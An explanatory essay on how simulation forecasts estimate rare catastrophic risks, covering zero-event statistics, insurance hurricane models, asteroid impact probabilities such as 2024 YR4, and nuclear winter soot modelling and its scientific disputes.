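# Simulating catastrophic risks, and why the shortage of data limits simulations of AI progress

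## What a simulation forecast is and what it needs

To make a simulation forecast, researchers write rules for how the parts of a system behave, turn them into a computer program and run it forward in time. Weather services do this every day. Insurers do it for hurricanes, astronomers for asteroids, epidemiologists for pandemics and climate scientists for the coming century, and a small group of researchers now does it for AI progress. The method matters most for catastrophes that could kill a large share of humanity or bring down civilization, because people usually estimate risks by counting past cases, and these catastrophes have few or none. But a simulation needs data of its own, and how much its output can be trusted depends on whether those data exist.

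### Why counting fails

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by dividing last year's fires by the number of houses, and with millions of houses the estimate is good. This method doesn't work for nuclear war. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so dividing the number of events by the roughly eighty years since then gives an annual risk of zero, which hardly anyone believes.

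Doctors have the same problem with new treatments. Suppose 100 patients undergo a new procedure and none is harmed. Quigley, Revie and Dawson use a case like this in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* to explain the "rule of three": after *n* trials without an event, the 95% upper limit on the chance of the event per trial is about 3/*n*, or 3% for the 100 patients. If the chance per trial is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without an event is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report a complication rate of zero, provided they have operated on more than 30 patients.

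For eighty years the shortcut gives 3.75% and the exact formula about 3.7%. So eighty years without an event are compatible, at the 95% level, with any yearly chance from zero to 3.7%. That range is very wide, because an event with a 3.7% yearly chance is about 98% likely to happen within a century, while one with a 0.1% yearly chance is less than 10% likely to.

People easily mistake the 3.7% ceiling for an estimate. Quigley and colleagues propose 2/(5*n*) as a best single guess, which for eighty years comes to 0.5% a year. They also point out that multiplying several such ceilings together compounds the pessimism in each. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* similarly criticizes such caution and recommends using any other information available about the event.

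The rule also assumes that the chance stays the same from year to year. This is doubtful for nuclear war, because the numbers of warheads and nuclear-armed states have changed several times since 1945. A ten-year-old technology also has only ten years to count, rather than eighty.

A longer record helps when a hazard is ancient. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*), so we can rule out any rate that makes 200,000 years of survival extremely improbable. They concluded that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. This result is reassuring about natural hazards such as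 volcanoes, but it doesn't apply to nuclear or biological weapons, which our ancestors did not face.

The record of the past can't include a catastrophe that killed everybody, because no one would be left to study it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that past frequencies therefore understate the risk of events that destroy all observers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their own limits on the extinction rate. They treated the arrival of creatures able to study their own past as a chance event, and found that the limits rise by less than a factor of two even if that arrival takes immensely long on average. If the extinction rate were high, the few lineages that produced scientists would mostly have produced them early, so those scientists would look back on a short record. This argument fails if science needs a nearly fixed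 span of time to emerge, close to 200,000 years, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that implausible.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the supposed bias altogether. In Thomas's toy example, a supervolcano may erupt before each generation, with an unknown chance, and each eruption may or may not end all life. Life's survival over many generations is evidence that eruptions are rare. But given that survival, the true rate is probably somewhat higher than the observed one. Thomas shows that these two corrections cancel, so the observed frequency is a fair guide to the true rate, just as it is when someone flips a coin many times to estimate its chance of heads.

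Thomas's argument seems stronger, but the dispute concerns only events that leave no survivors. A pandemic that killed one person in ten, for example, would be in the historical record. For most catastrophes, data is scarce because there have been too few years to observe.

### Building the whole from its parts

Near misses provide some information about a disaster that has not been observed. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) gives the example of an asteroid of a size that has a 0.004 chance of striking Earth each year. A century of records will most likely contain no strike, but it may well contain asteroids that passed close by, which help to estimate the chance of a strike.

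A simulation joins parts that people can observe separately into a whole that nobody has observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a simulation narrowly as a program that uses step-by-step methods to explore the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model.

An invented dam will show what goes into one. The dam stands above a town, and in eighty years water has never gone over the top. A very simple simulation model of it has one equation, which the computer applies once for each day:

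S(t+1) = S(t) + c × A × R(t) − O(t)

Tomorrow's water in the reservoir, S(t+1), is today's water, S(t), plus the inflow from rain, c·A·R(t), minus the outflow through the spillway, O(t). R(t) is the day's rainfall, A is the area of land that drains into the reservoir, and c is the share of the rain that runs off that land instead of soaking in.

Each ingredient needs its own kind of data. The equation rests on the law that water does not vanish, which physicists tested long ago. A and c are parameters, numbers that somebody has to measure, fit or guess. A can be read off a map, and c can be estimated from years of records of both the rain and the river. The starting condition is today's water level, which takes one gauge reading. Rainfall is an outside input, so it has to come from weather records or another model.

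If 200 millimetres of rain fall in a day on 100 square kilometres, the total is 20 million cubic metres of water. If half of it runs off (c = 0.5), 10 million reach the reservoir, the spillway releases 3 million, and the remaining 7 million fit into the 8 million of spare room. If c is 0.6, the reservoir gains 9 million and the town floods. The town floods whenever c is above 0.55. If every value of c between 0.4 and 0.6 is equally likely, a quarter of the runs end in a flood, and if such a storm comes once in 200 years, the yearly chance of a flood from it is 1 in 800. That is about a thirtieth of the ceiling that counting gives for an event that has never happened, and every number in the calculation came from something people can observe.

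This small example illustrates most of the vocabulary of modelling. *Calibration* means choosing parameter values so that the model agrees with observations. Here, engineers adjust c until the computed water levels match the measured ones. In a *hindcast*, or backtest, they run the model over a past period and compare the result with what happened. This is a much stronger test if they didn't use that period for calibration. An *ensemble* is a set of many runs, with different parameters, starting points or whole models, that shows a range of outcomes. The share of runs that end badly is a probability only if the modeller had good reason to spread the values that way. If c had been spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.5, for example, no run would have flooded the town. A *conditional projection* is a result that holds if a stated input follows an assumed path. For example, the dam overtops if 200 millimetres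 of rain fall, or the climate warms by some amount if emissions follow a given course.

Uncertainty about the value of c is *parameter uncertainty*. More measurements can reduce it, and an ensemble can show how it affects the forecast. *Structural uncertainty* is uncertainty about whether the equations are right. For example, a landslide could fall into the reservoir or the spillway gate could jam, but the equation includes neither, so running the model more times will not reveal these risks. Uncertainty about c is also partly structural, because c stands in for soil, slopes and roots that the model leaves out. Modellers call this substitution *parametrization*. If the engineers fitted c to ordinary storms on dry ground, it may be badly wrong for an extreme storm on ground that is already soaked.

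Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what hidden flaws do to very small probabilities. Let X be the catastrophe and A, in their notation, the event that the argument for the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A risk report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the chance of a flaw in the argument is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand. The total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. One in a thousand is a modest flaw rate to assume. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones.

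Extra uncertainty could raise or lower a middling probability, but it could hardly lower a figure of one in a billion. The same flaw rates would barely change the dam's 1 in 800. Ord and colleagues also think that the usual split between parameter and model uncertainty is too coarse, because it leaves out failures in the background theory and mistakes in the calculation. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used Imperial units where another expected metric ones. A second, independent argument reduces the danger of relying on a flawed one but doesn't remove it.

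An agent-based simulation uses local rules for each individual instead of equations like the dam's, and the modeller observes how the whole group behaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, in which agents of two colours on a chessboard prefer neighbours of their own colour. Even a mild preference led to complete segregation, although no rule required it.

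Two fields use the term *world model* differently. In the older sense, it is a simulation meant to represent a whole system, such as the world economy and its resources, well enough to answer "what if" questions. In machine learning, it is a model learned from data that predicts how an environment will respond to an action. A robot, for example, can use one to try out a move before making it. People write the equations of the first kind, so they can examine and dispute each one. The second kind learns both its structure and its numbers from recorded examples, so it has the least information to base its predictions on where no examples exist.

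### Simulation among the other methods

Simulation is one of several ways to estimate the likelihood of an unprecedented disaster. Beard and colleagues collected 67 published claims about the likelihood of such events, across 13 kinds of hazard. They sorted the methods behind these claims, along with some untried methods, into ten groups. They rated each group on four criteria: rigour (how well it uses the little evidence there is), the handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research teams, and utility for policy and communication. The ratings for seven of the ten groups are as follows.

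| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large existing models | High | High | Very Low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
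| Structured expert elicitation | High/Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Extrapolation assumes that a past pattern continues, for instance that very large disasters follow the same curve as small ones. A toy model may only multiply the probabilities along a chain of events. The results look objective but can be badly wrong. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic. Both used the same toy model, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

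A fault tree starts from the failure and works backwards, through "and" and "or" gates, to the events that could cause it. It is poorly suited to causes that depend on one another. For example, the storm that fills the reservoir may also cut the power to the spillway gate. Bayesian networks can represent these dependencies, but the analyst has to supply a probability for each one.

Forecasters use expert judgement where nothing else is available. Of the 66 sources in the survey, 45% relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on artificial intelligence. Researchers have since built equation-based models of AI progress. Beard and colleagues would like to see more structured elicitation, in which experts give estimates, read one another's reasons and revise their estimates.

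The adapted large models have the best ratings in the table, but the ratings are informal, and these models, of influenza, climate and asteroids, had long records of observation to draw on. Those ratings don't carry over to a new simulation of something that nobody has measured. Most builders of the adapted models also did not design them for catastrophes. An extreme run is therefore an outlier, and specialists disagree over whether it is a warning or a fault in the model.

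Seth Baum of GCRI, a research institute for global catastrophic risk, replied to the survey in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). Baum noticed that the methods with the best results are generally also the hardest to use. The reply also separates the chance of an event from its severity. Estimating whether water will go over the dam takes different data from estimating how many people in the town would die. Baum doubts that a number is always necessary. If clearing the spillway costs next to nothing, the town should clear it whether the risk is 1 in 800 or 1 in 8,000. Baum also thinks decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure. Beard and colleagues broadly agreed in their answer, *Existential Risk Assessment*, though they thought researchers could still easily improve how they choose and apply methods.

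### What to ask of a simulation

Anyone judging a simulation of a catastrophe can begin with four questions. The dam example illustrates the kind of answers to expect.

The reliability of a simulation forecast depends on whether known laws govern the system, whether anyone has observed its parts, whether anyone knows its inputs, and whether the model has passed a test on data its builders didn't fit it to. Known laws govern water in a reservoir, but no law as well established governs an arms race or a research laboratory. The engineers have a map, a gauge and some decades of rain and river flow records, but few readings from soaked ground. Nobody can say when the great storm will come, but rain gauges across the region give a fair idea of how often to expect one. The engineers could test their model only on storms smaller than the one they fear.

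## Insurance catastrophe models and asteroid impacts

Insurers who simulate hurricanes and earthquakes, and astronomers who simulate the paths of asteroids, are about as well supplied with data as the dam's engineers. The disasters they study are rare, but the processes behind them can be observed often. A particular town may go two centuries without a devastating hurricane, but storms come ashore somewhere along the coast in most years, and each one produces wind readings and repair bills. An asteroid that could wreck a city hits Earth once in several thousand years, but astronomers constantly measure the positions of near-Earth asteroids, which all follow the same law of gravity.

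### From a simulated storm to an insured loss

Insurers use a *catastrophe model* to estimate how much they might have to pay out in a bad year. The model is a chain of calculations that starts with the weather and ends with the claims. Gao (2026), in *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence*, divides a typical one into hazard, vulnerability and financial modules.

The hazard module begins with a catalogue of artificial storms. The historical record holds only a few hundred usable storms, so modellers copy them and vary their features until they have tens of thousands, each with a yearly frequency. For each artificial storm, the module then calculates the hazard at each insured address, which for a hurricane is mainly the peak wind speed.

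The modellers also need the *exposure*, which is the property in the storm's path. *Modeling natural and man-made catastrophe*, by Verisk, a company that sells these models, lists property values, construction types and occupancy classes among the inputs. The vulnerability module then applies a *damage curve* to each building. The curve gives the average share of a building's value that a given wind speed destroys. A timber house has a different curve from a concrete office block.

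Suppose an artificial storm brings winds of 50 metres per second to a timber house worth $300,000. If the damage curve gives a loss of 10% of the house's value at that speed, the damage is $30,000. The financial module then applies the terms of the policy, so with a $5,000 deductible the insurer pays $25,000. The computer adds up the payments for all the houses to get the insurer's loss from that storm, and repeats the calculation for every storm in the catalogue.

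An invented insurer with only three types of storm in its catalogue shows what comes out at the end.

| Storm | Chance per year | Loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1 in 10 | $10 million | $1 million |
| Severe | 1 in 50 | $100 million | $2 million |
| Extreme | 1 in 200 | $600 million | $3 million |

The *average annual loss* is the sum of the last column, $6 million. Half of it comes from a storm so rare that most of the insurer's staff will never see one. To cover its claims, the insurer has to collect at least $6 million in premiums in an average year.

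The average doesn't tell the insurer how bad a single year could get. For that it uses the *exceedance probability curve*, which gives, for every amount *x*, the chance that the year's total loss *L* is greater than *x*:

EP(x) = P(L > x)

In this example, the storms are independent and each type comes at most once a year. The loss exceeds $500 million only if the extreme storm comes, so EP($500 million) is 0.5%. It exceeds $50 million if the severe or the extreme storm comes, which has a chance of 1 − 0.98 × 0.995, or about 2.5%. It exceeds $5 million in about 12% of years. An insurer with $110 million in reserve could pay for a moderate and a severe storm in the same year, so it would go bankrupt only in the 0.5% of years when the extreme storm comes.

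The insurer could not have learned this from its own records. The chance that 100 years contain at least one 1-in-200-year storm is

1 − (1 − 1/200)^100 ≈ 39%

So there is a 61% chance that a century of records contains no extreme storm. If the smaller storms came at their usual rate, the insurer would then calculate an average annual loss of $3 million, half the true figure. With one extreme storm in the record, it would calculate $9 million, so no number of extreme storms in a 100-year record would give the right answer.

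A catastrophe model makes up for scarce local data by using data from other places. Modellers can learn almost as much about a town's risk from a hurricane that missed it by a hundred kilometres as from one that hit it, and repair bills from one state help them estimate the damage curve for another. But their estimates of how often the very worst storms occur still extrapolate beyond the historical record, because they created those storms by scaling up milder ones.

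### Hurricane Andrew

Before 1992, most insurers estimated hurricane losses from past claims. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Are insurers prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016), they did not monitor their exposure, and used the premiums they collected to approximate their potential losses. Hurricane Hugo, a Category 4 storm, hit South Carolina in 1989, but its strongest winds missed Charleston and crossed a thinly populated area, so insurers paid only $4 billion. That loss misled the industry into believing that a hurricane anywhere on the coast would cost it at most about $7 billion.

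Hurricane Andrew struck South Florida on 24 August 1992, the first major hurricane to make landfall in the state in 17 years. Within hours, Applied Insurance Research (AIR), a small modelling firm Karen Clark had founded five years earlier, told its clients that insured losses could exceed $13 billion. The industry's early guesses were in the mid-single-digit billions, according to Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026). One underwriter at Lloyd's of London replied to AIR's estimate, "a few mobile homes and an Air Force base, how much can it be?" In *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today*, Clark recalls that she took a few hours to find the courage to release the number and did not fully believe it herself.

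Hurricane Andrew caused about $15.5 billion in insured losses, and 11 insurance companies became insolvent, according to Verisk's *Twenty-five years after Hurricane Andrew, AIR analyzes the impact*. In *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (November 1992), Clark objected to calling Andrew a freak storm, arguing that it was far from the worst that could happen and that insurers should have expected the damage. Insurers that had seen no reason to buy catastrophe models before Andrew began buying them.

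If $13 billion was AIR's best guess, it was about 16% too low, but accounts differ on what the figure meant. Clark describes it as an amount losses could exceed, while Churney and Ma (2012), writing for the same company, describe it as the level losses could reach. On either reading, it was much closer to the actual losses than the $7 billion ceiling. It is also a better test than any hindcast because AIR committed to the figure before anyone knew the actual losses.

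Hurricane Andrew tested only part of the model, though. The storm had already arrived, so AIR's loss estimate depended on its wind speeds, exposure data and damage curves, which turned out to be roughly right, and not on its catalogue's estimate of how likely such a storm was. Modellers can keep checking the tested parts as more storms arrive, but they cannot check the frequency of a 1-in-200-year storm this way. AIR Worldwide (2012), as the firm later called itself, compared its real-time estimates with the final losses from hurricanes between 1992 and 2011. It also compared modelled with observed claims for houses, separately for buildings, contents and living expenses. The firm ran these checks itself, but outsiders with claims data could do the same.

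When Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, the levees around New Orleans broke and most of the city flooded. The catastrophe models of the time dealt mainly with wind and coastal storm surge and did not simulate levee failure, so early modelled losses fell well short of the final losses. Better damage curves for roofs would not have fixed this, because the models lacked an entire step.

Another structural gap, according to Gao, is that modelling firms build separate models for each region and type of hazard, such as Atlantic hurricanes and Chinese typhoons, and then set the correlations between them by hand. An insurer with policies in both regions may therefore underestimate the chance of a bad year in both at once, for example when a shift in Pacific Ocean temperatures affects storms on two continents. Gao also complains that updates take years and that changing the parameters can greatly change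 the results, and so the price of insurance. Gao is promoting a replacement, in which AI weather models generate the storms, and so has a reason to stress these faults. But the point about correlations matters for estimating the worst years, because several things often go wrong together in those years.

### How simulated orbits become a probability

Modeling an asteroid impact is far simpler than modeling a hurricane. An asteroid model tracks one object, which moves under well-tested laws, to predict whether it will be in the same place as Earth on a certain date. The main missing information is the asteroid's exact current orbit.

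Roa, Farnocchia and Chesley (2021), in *A novel approach to asteroid impact monitoring and hazard assessment*, set out the method used at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Telescopes supply a series of positions, each with some error. Analysts look for the orbit that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Q = Σ (oᵢ − pᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here oᵢ is an observed position, pᵢ is the position that a candidate orbit predicts for the same moment, and σᵢ is the likely size of the error in that observation. More accurate observations therefore count for more. Many orbits close to the best one fit the observations almost as well.

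In the simplest method, the computer draws many orbits from this cloud, each one a *virtual asteroid*, and runs them forward under gravity. The share that hit Earth is the impact probability. If 30 out of 1,000 virtual asteroids hit, the probability is 3%.

Counting hits works poorly when the probability is tiny. By the rule of three, 10,000 virtual asteroids without a hit only show that the chance is probably below 0.03%, and a chance near that limit would still be worrying for an asteroid that could destroy a city. The laboratory's newer system, Sentry-II, uses 10,000 virtual asteroids to find the dates on which the real one might come near Earth. For each date, it adds a made-up observation that the asteroid hits Earth, then searches for an orbit that fits both this and the real observations. If it finds one, it samples heavily around that orbit to estimate the probability of impact. Roa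 and colleagues calculate that the system finds 99% of possible impacts whose probability is 3 in 10 million.

Independent systems agree fairly well even on collisions this unlikely. *NEOForCE* (2025) compared a new program with Sentry-II on five asteroids. The new program found most of the possible collisions that Sentry-II had reported with a chance above 1 in 10 million. It also found several that Sentry-II had not reported, with chances between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million.

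### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. Three monitoring centres, one at NASA, one at the European Space Agency (ESA) and one in Italy, soon estimated a chance of about 0.05% that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. Borzych (2025) traces the later estimates in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA. The chance passed 1% on 27 January 2025, which triggered the first real asteroid warning to the United Nations' member states. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and was well below 1% two days later. On 24 February the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025) ended the warning, with the chance at 0.004%.

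The three centres' estimates of the chance of impact sometimes differed. In the second half of January they were 0.5%, 0.99% and 0.89%, and at the peak they were 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%. The analysts held meetings to find out why. According to slides by Davide Farnocchia, who computed the NASA figures, they compared how much weight to give each observation, which ones to discard, and errors in timing (*Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (2025)). The largest gap was about a factor of two, and the centres could trace it to particular observations.

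The data came in unevenly. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full moon stopped all observation from 9 to 15 February. Adding just two new positions after that gap produced the record 3.1% impact probability. By then the asteroid was so faint that only large telescopes were of much use, and observations from several of the largest on Earth brought the probability down in the following days.

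Radar could probably have settled the matter weeks earlier. It measures distance very precisely, but only while an asteroid is close. By about 29 December, before anyone knew that the object was unusual, it had moved out of range of the one suitable working radar. The Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico could have detected it for longer, but had collapsed in 2020. Old photographs can also help. In 2004 the estimated probability that the asteroid Apophis would hit Earth reached nearly 3%, and the alert ended within days, when astronomers found images of it from three months before its discovery.

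The harm an impact would do was harder to estimate than the asteroid's path. In early 2025 the analysts knew only that the asteroid was between 40 and 90 metres wide. At the same density and speed, a 90-metre asteroid has about eleven times the mass and energy of a 40-metre one. The James Webb Space Telescope later narrowed the estimate to about 60 metres.

### Why the probability rose first

The possible positions of 2024 YR4 on the possible impact date in 2032 formed a long, thin strip, and Earth covered a short piece of it. Suppose the strip is a million kilometres long and every position on it is equally likely. Earth is about 12,800 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is 1.3%. If new observations shorten the strip to 400,000 kilometres and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3.2%. Nothing about the asteroid has changed, but Earth now takes up a larger share of the uncertain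 region, as the B612 Foundation's *Asteroid Institute Analyzes 2024 YR4 Impact Risk* explains. As further observations shorten the strip, the chance keeps rising while Earth remains inside it and falls to zero if Earth is left outside.

Experts told the public throughout that the impact probability would probably fall to zero. Announcing zero from the start would still have been wrong, because a 3% chance means that about three out of 100 such asteroids will hit. Today's probability has to equal the average over all the possible outcomes, including those impacts. Farnocchia also simulated how the probability itself could change, and on 4 February showed ten possible paths. Most likely it would drop below 0.1%, but in the worst case it rose above 20%.

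For the same reason, the collapse of the estimate for one asteroid doesn't prove whether 3.1% was right. Farnocchia's slides suggest a rough check over a longer period. Objects of this size hit Earth about once in 5,000 years, so if one in a hundred alerts at the 1% level ends in an impact, such alerts should come about once in 50 years. If they came every year, something would be wrong with the method.

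### The chance of hitting the Moon

Earth was safe, but the same strip of positions crossed the Moon. NASA put the chance of a lunar impact at 1.7% in February 2025, and further observations raised it to 3.8% in April and 4.3% in June. By then the asteroid had faded from view, and telescopes on the ground would not see it again until 2028. *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an impact would release as much energy as 6.5 million tons of TNT and leave a crater about a kilometre wide.

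de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, found it earlier, with the Webb telescope, on 18 and 26 February 2026. Their figures are complete enough to redo the calculation by hand. Before these observations, the best estimate of the asteroid's position along the strip was −269,000 kilometres, measured from Earth, with a standard deviation of 23,000. It would hit the Moon if the true position was between −260,500 and −257,870, a window only 2,630 kilometres wide. About 4.2% of a bell curve with that centre and spread lies inside the window, which nearly matches the published 4.3%.

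The same numbers show the rise and fall without any shift in the best estimate. Here the centre stays at −269,000 kilometres and only the uncertainty shrinks:

| Standard deviation | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|
| 23,000 km | 4.2% |
| 10,000 km | 6.5% |
| 5,000 km | 3.2% |
| 2,000 km | 0.001% |

The real observations moved the best estimate to −280,610 kilometres and cut the standard deviation to 720 kilometres, without passing through the cases in the middle of this table. The edge of the Moon's window was then 28 standard deviations away. The asteroid will miss the Moon's centre by about 22,900 kilometres. NASA (2026) stressed that the asteroid had not changed course and that astronomers just knew its orbit better.

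The Webb images also tested the old forecast. The asteroid appeared half a standard deviation from where the 2025 orbit had predicted, well within the stated error. De Wit and colleagues also checked the effect of a force missing from their gravity-only model. Sunlight warms an asteroid, and the heat it gives off pushes it very slightly. Allowing for this push widened the uncertainty by just 5%, whereas the builders of hurricane models had no estimate of how much uncertainty the New Orleans levees added.

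Analysts could correct the forecast because they had little need to doubt their equations, and because each good new position improved the prediction for 2032 within a day or so. Getting data quickly mattered as much as the physics. If the asteroid had become too faint to observe a few weeks sooner, the estimated chance of impact would have stayed at 2 or 3% until 2028, even with the same equations.

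An insurer has to wait much longer to find its mistakes. If its catalogue lists the extreme storm as coming once in 200 years, but the true rate is once in 100, the chance of a century without such a storm is 37%, compared with 61% if the catalogue were right. Even after a hundred years of claims, the insurer might not discover that it had been charging half of what it should for its worst risk.

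## Nuclear winter, epidemics and World3

Insurers can correct their hurricane models when new hurricanes strike, but nobody has seen two nuclear-armed states destroy each other's cities, or industrial civilization collapse worldwide. Pandemics are more familiar, but the last one to kill on the scale that epidemiologists feared in early 2020 was the 1918 influenza. Researchers have simulated all three. Nuclear winter researchers understand the physics of smoke and sunlight but don't know how much soot to put into their models. Epidemiologists know how infections multiply but have no law for how frightened people behave. World3, a 1972 simulation of the world economy, needed laws for technology and society, which its builders had to guess.

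### From targets to famine

Nuclear winter is the long spell of cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities might cause after a nuclear war. Hot air above the fires carries soot upwards. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain removes most soot within a week or so. The stratosphere above it has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which makes it rise further (called self-lofting). With less sunlight at the ground, the land cools, rainfall drops and harvests fail. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, follows this chain from the choice of targets to the effects on society, and points out that uncertainty accumulates along the way.

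Everything after the fires depends on the mass of soot that reaches the stratosphere, M, which we can write as a product:

M = N × A × F × b × s × h

Each of N weapons sets fire to an area A that holds F kilograms of fuel per square metre. A share b of that fuel burns, each kilogram burned yields s kilograms of soot, and a share h of the soot reaches the stratosphere. A war scenario fixes N. Suppose the best guesses for the other five factors give a total of 5 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, and each factor is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the total is uncertain by a factor of about 4.7, or roughly 1 to 24 million tonnes. But the errors probably aren't independent. A city with less fuel than expected produces less soot, and its weaker fires also lift a smaller share of it into the stratosphere, so the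 true range is wider.

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published *Nuclear winter*, usually called the TTAPS study after their initials, in 1983. They used models developed for volcanic eruptions and found that, in many simulated wars of several thousand megatons, average light levels could fall to a few percent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. In *Climate and Smoke* (1990), Turco, Toon and colleagues described these figures as first-order estimates that assumed average annual sunlight and treated land and ocean separately. Other studies later in the 1980s predicted less extreme cold but still found a catastrophe.

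In 2007, Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov used a modern climate model that linked the atmosphere and ocean to simulate the climate after a war between the United States and Russia, with 150 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere. *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment with a different, more detailed model. In both models, the world was about 9.5°C colder than normal a year after the war, with a difference of less than 0.2°C between them. Much of the Northern Hemisphere froze in summer. In the newer model, sunlight at the surface stayed below 40% of normal for three years.

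The two models differed more in how long the soot lasted. In the newer one, soot particles stuck together into larger ones, which fell faster. The soot took 3.5 years instead of 4.6 to drop to about 37% of its starting mass. But the larger particles also blocked more light while they were in the air, so the cooling was no weaker.

This agreement is good evidence about how the climate would respond to 150 million tonnes of soot, but not about whether a war would produce that much. Both teams started from the same figure, which Robock's team had rounded down from an estimate of 180 million tonnes for 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each. Coupe and colleagues call the number of weapons, their yields and their targets the greatest uncertainty, and think research can't reduce it. The largest of the four scenarios that the National Academies propose for future studies has 2,000 warheads. The National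 Academies also think a country would be more likely to use about half of its arsenal than to use all of it, which is what some earlier studies assumed.

Robock's group took the last steps, to crops and deaths, in 2022. They fed the simulated weather into models of crops and fisheries, and then compared the calories left in each country with what its people need. Three of their scenarios show the range:

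| Soot in the stratosphere | War | Fall in calories from crops | People without food at the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 7% | 255 million |
| 47 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | up to 50% | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | about 90% | 5.3 billion |

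The figures in the last column depend on what people do as well as on the weather. They are based on the assumption that every country stops exporting food and that people eat half of the grain they used to feed to livestock. The same group also calculated that there would be enough food for everyone, even with 47 million tonnes of soot, if people ate all of that grain, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world. So the same war and weather lead to 2.5 billion deaths or to almost no starvation, depending on an assumption about trade and sharing that can't be tested with a climate model. Equal sharing seems very unlikely after a nuclear war, but a complete and lasting halt to the food trade is also an assumption.

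### The dispute over how high the soot rises

In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, challenged how earlier studies had modelled the smaller war, between India and Pakistan with a hundred 15-kiloton weapons. Those studies had started with 5 million tonnes of soot already high in the atmosphere. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner's group first simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke, then ran a climate model.

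Their simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below 5 million, but the vast majority of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather could still remove it. None of these runs produced a nuclear winter. When they instead placed 5 million tonnes between 9 and 13 kilometres up, their model cooled about as much as the earlier ones had. The two sides' climate models therefore produce similar results from the same input, which considerably narrows the disagreement. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) likewise attributes the two groups' opposite conclusions to how they treat the source of the soot and what kind of fire they expect.

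There are two main kinds of large fire. In a firestorm, many fires merge under a single column of rising air, which draws in wind from all sides and burns nearly everything. In a conflagration, a front of fire moves with the wind, and its smoke generally doesn't rise as high. Robock's group objected that Reisner's fires had too little fuel and too much wind, that the simulation left out the heat water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud, and that it stopped too early. They also pointed out that the simulated landscape was a suburb of Atlanta with a country club, rather than a city in India or Pakistan.

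Reisner's group answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*. They ran further simulations with a range of fuel loads, said that their surface winds of 2.4 metres per second were not too strong for a firestorm, and argued that a short run was enough because most of the soot that can rise high does so early. They agreed that their simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one is unlikely in dense Indian and Pakistani cities, where concrete buildings dominate. They also explained that their soot figure was an upper limit, because they had assumed that all the burned fuel became soot. The figures of 3.7 and 5 million tonnes are therefore close partly by accident.

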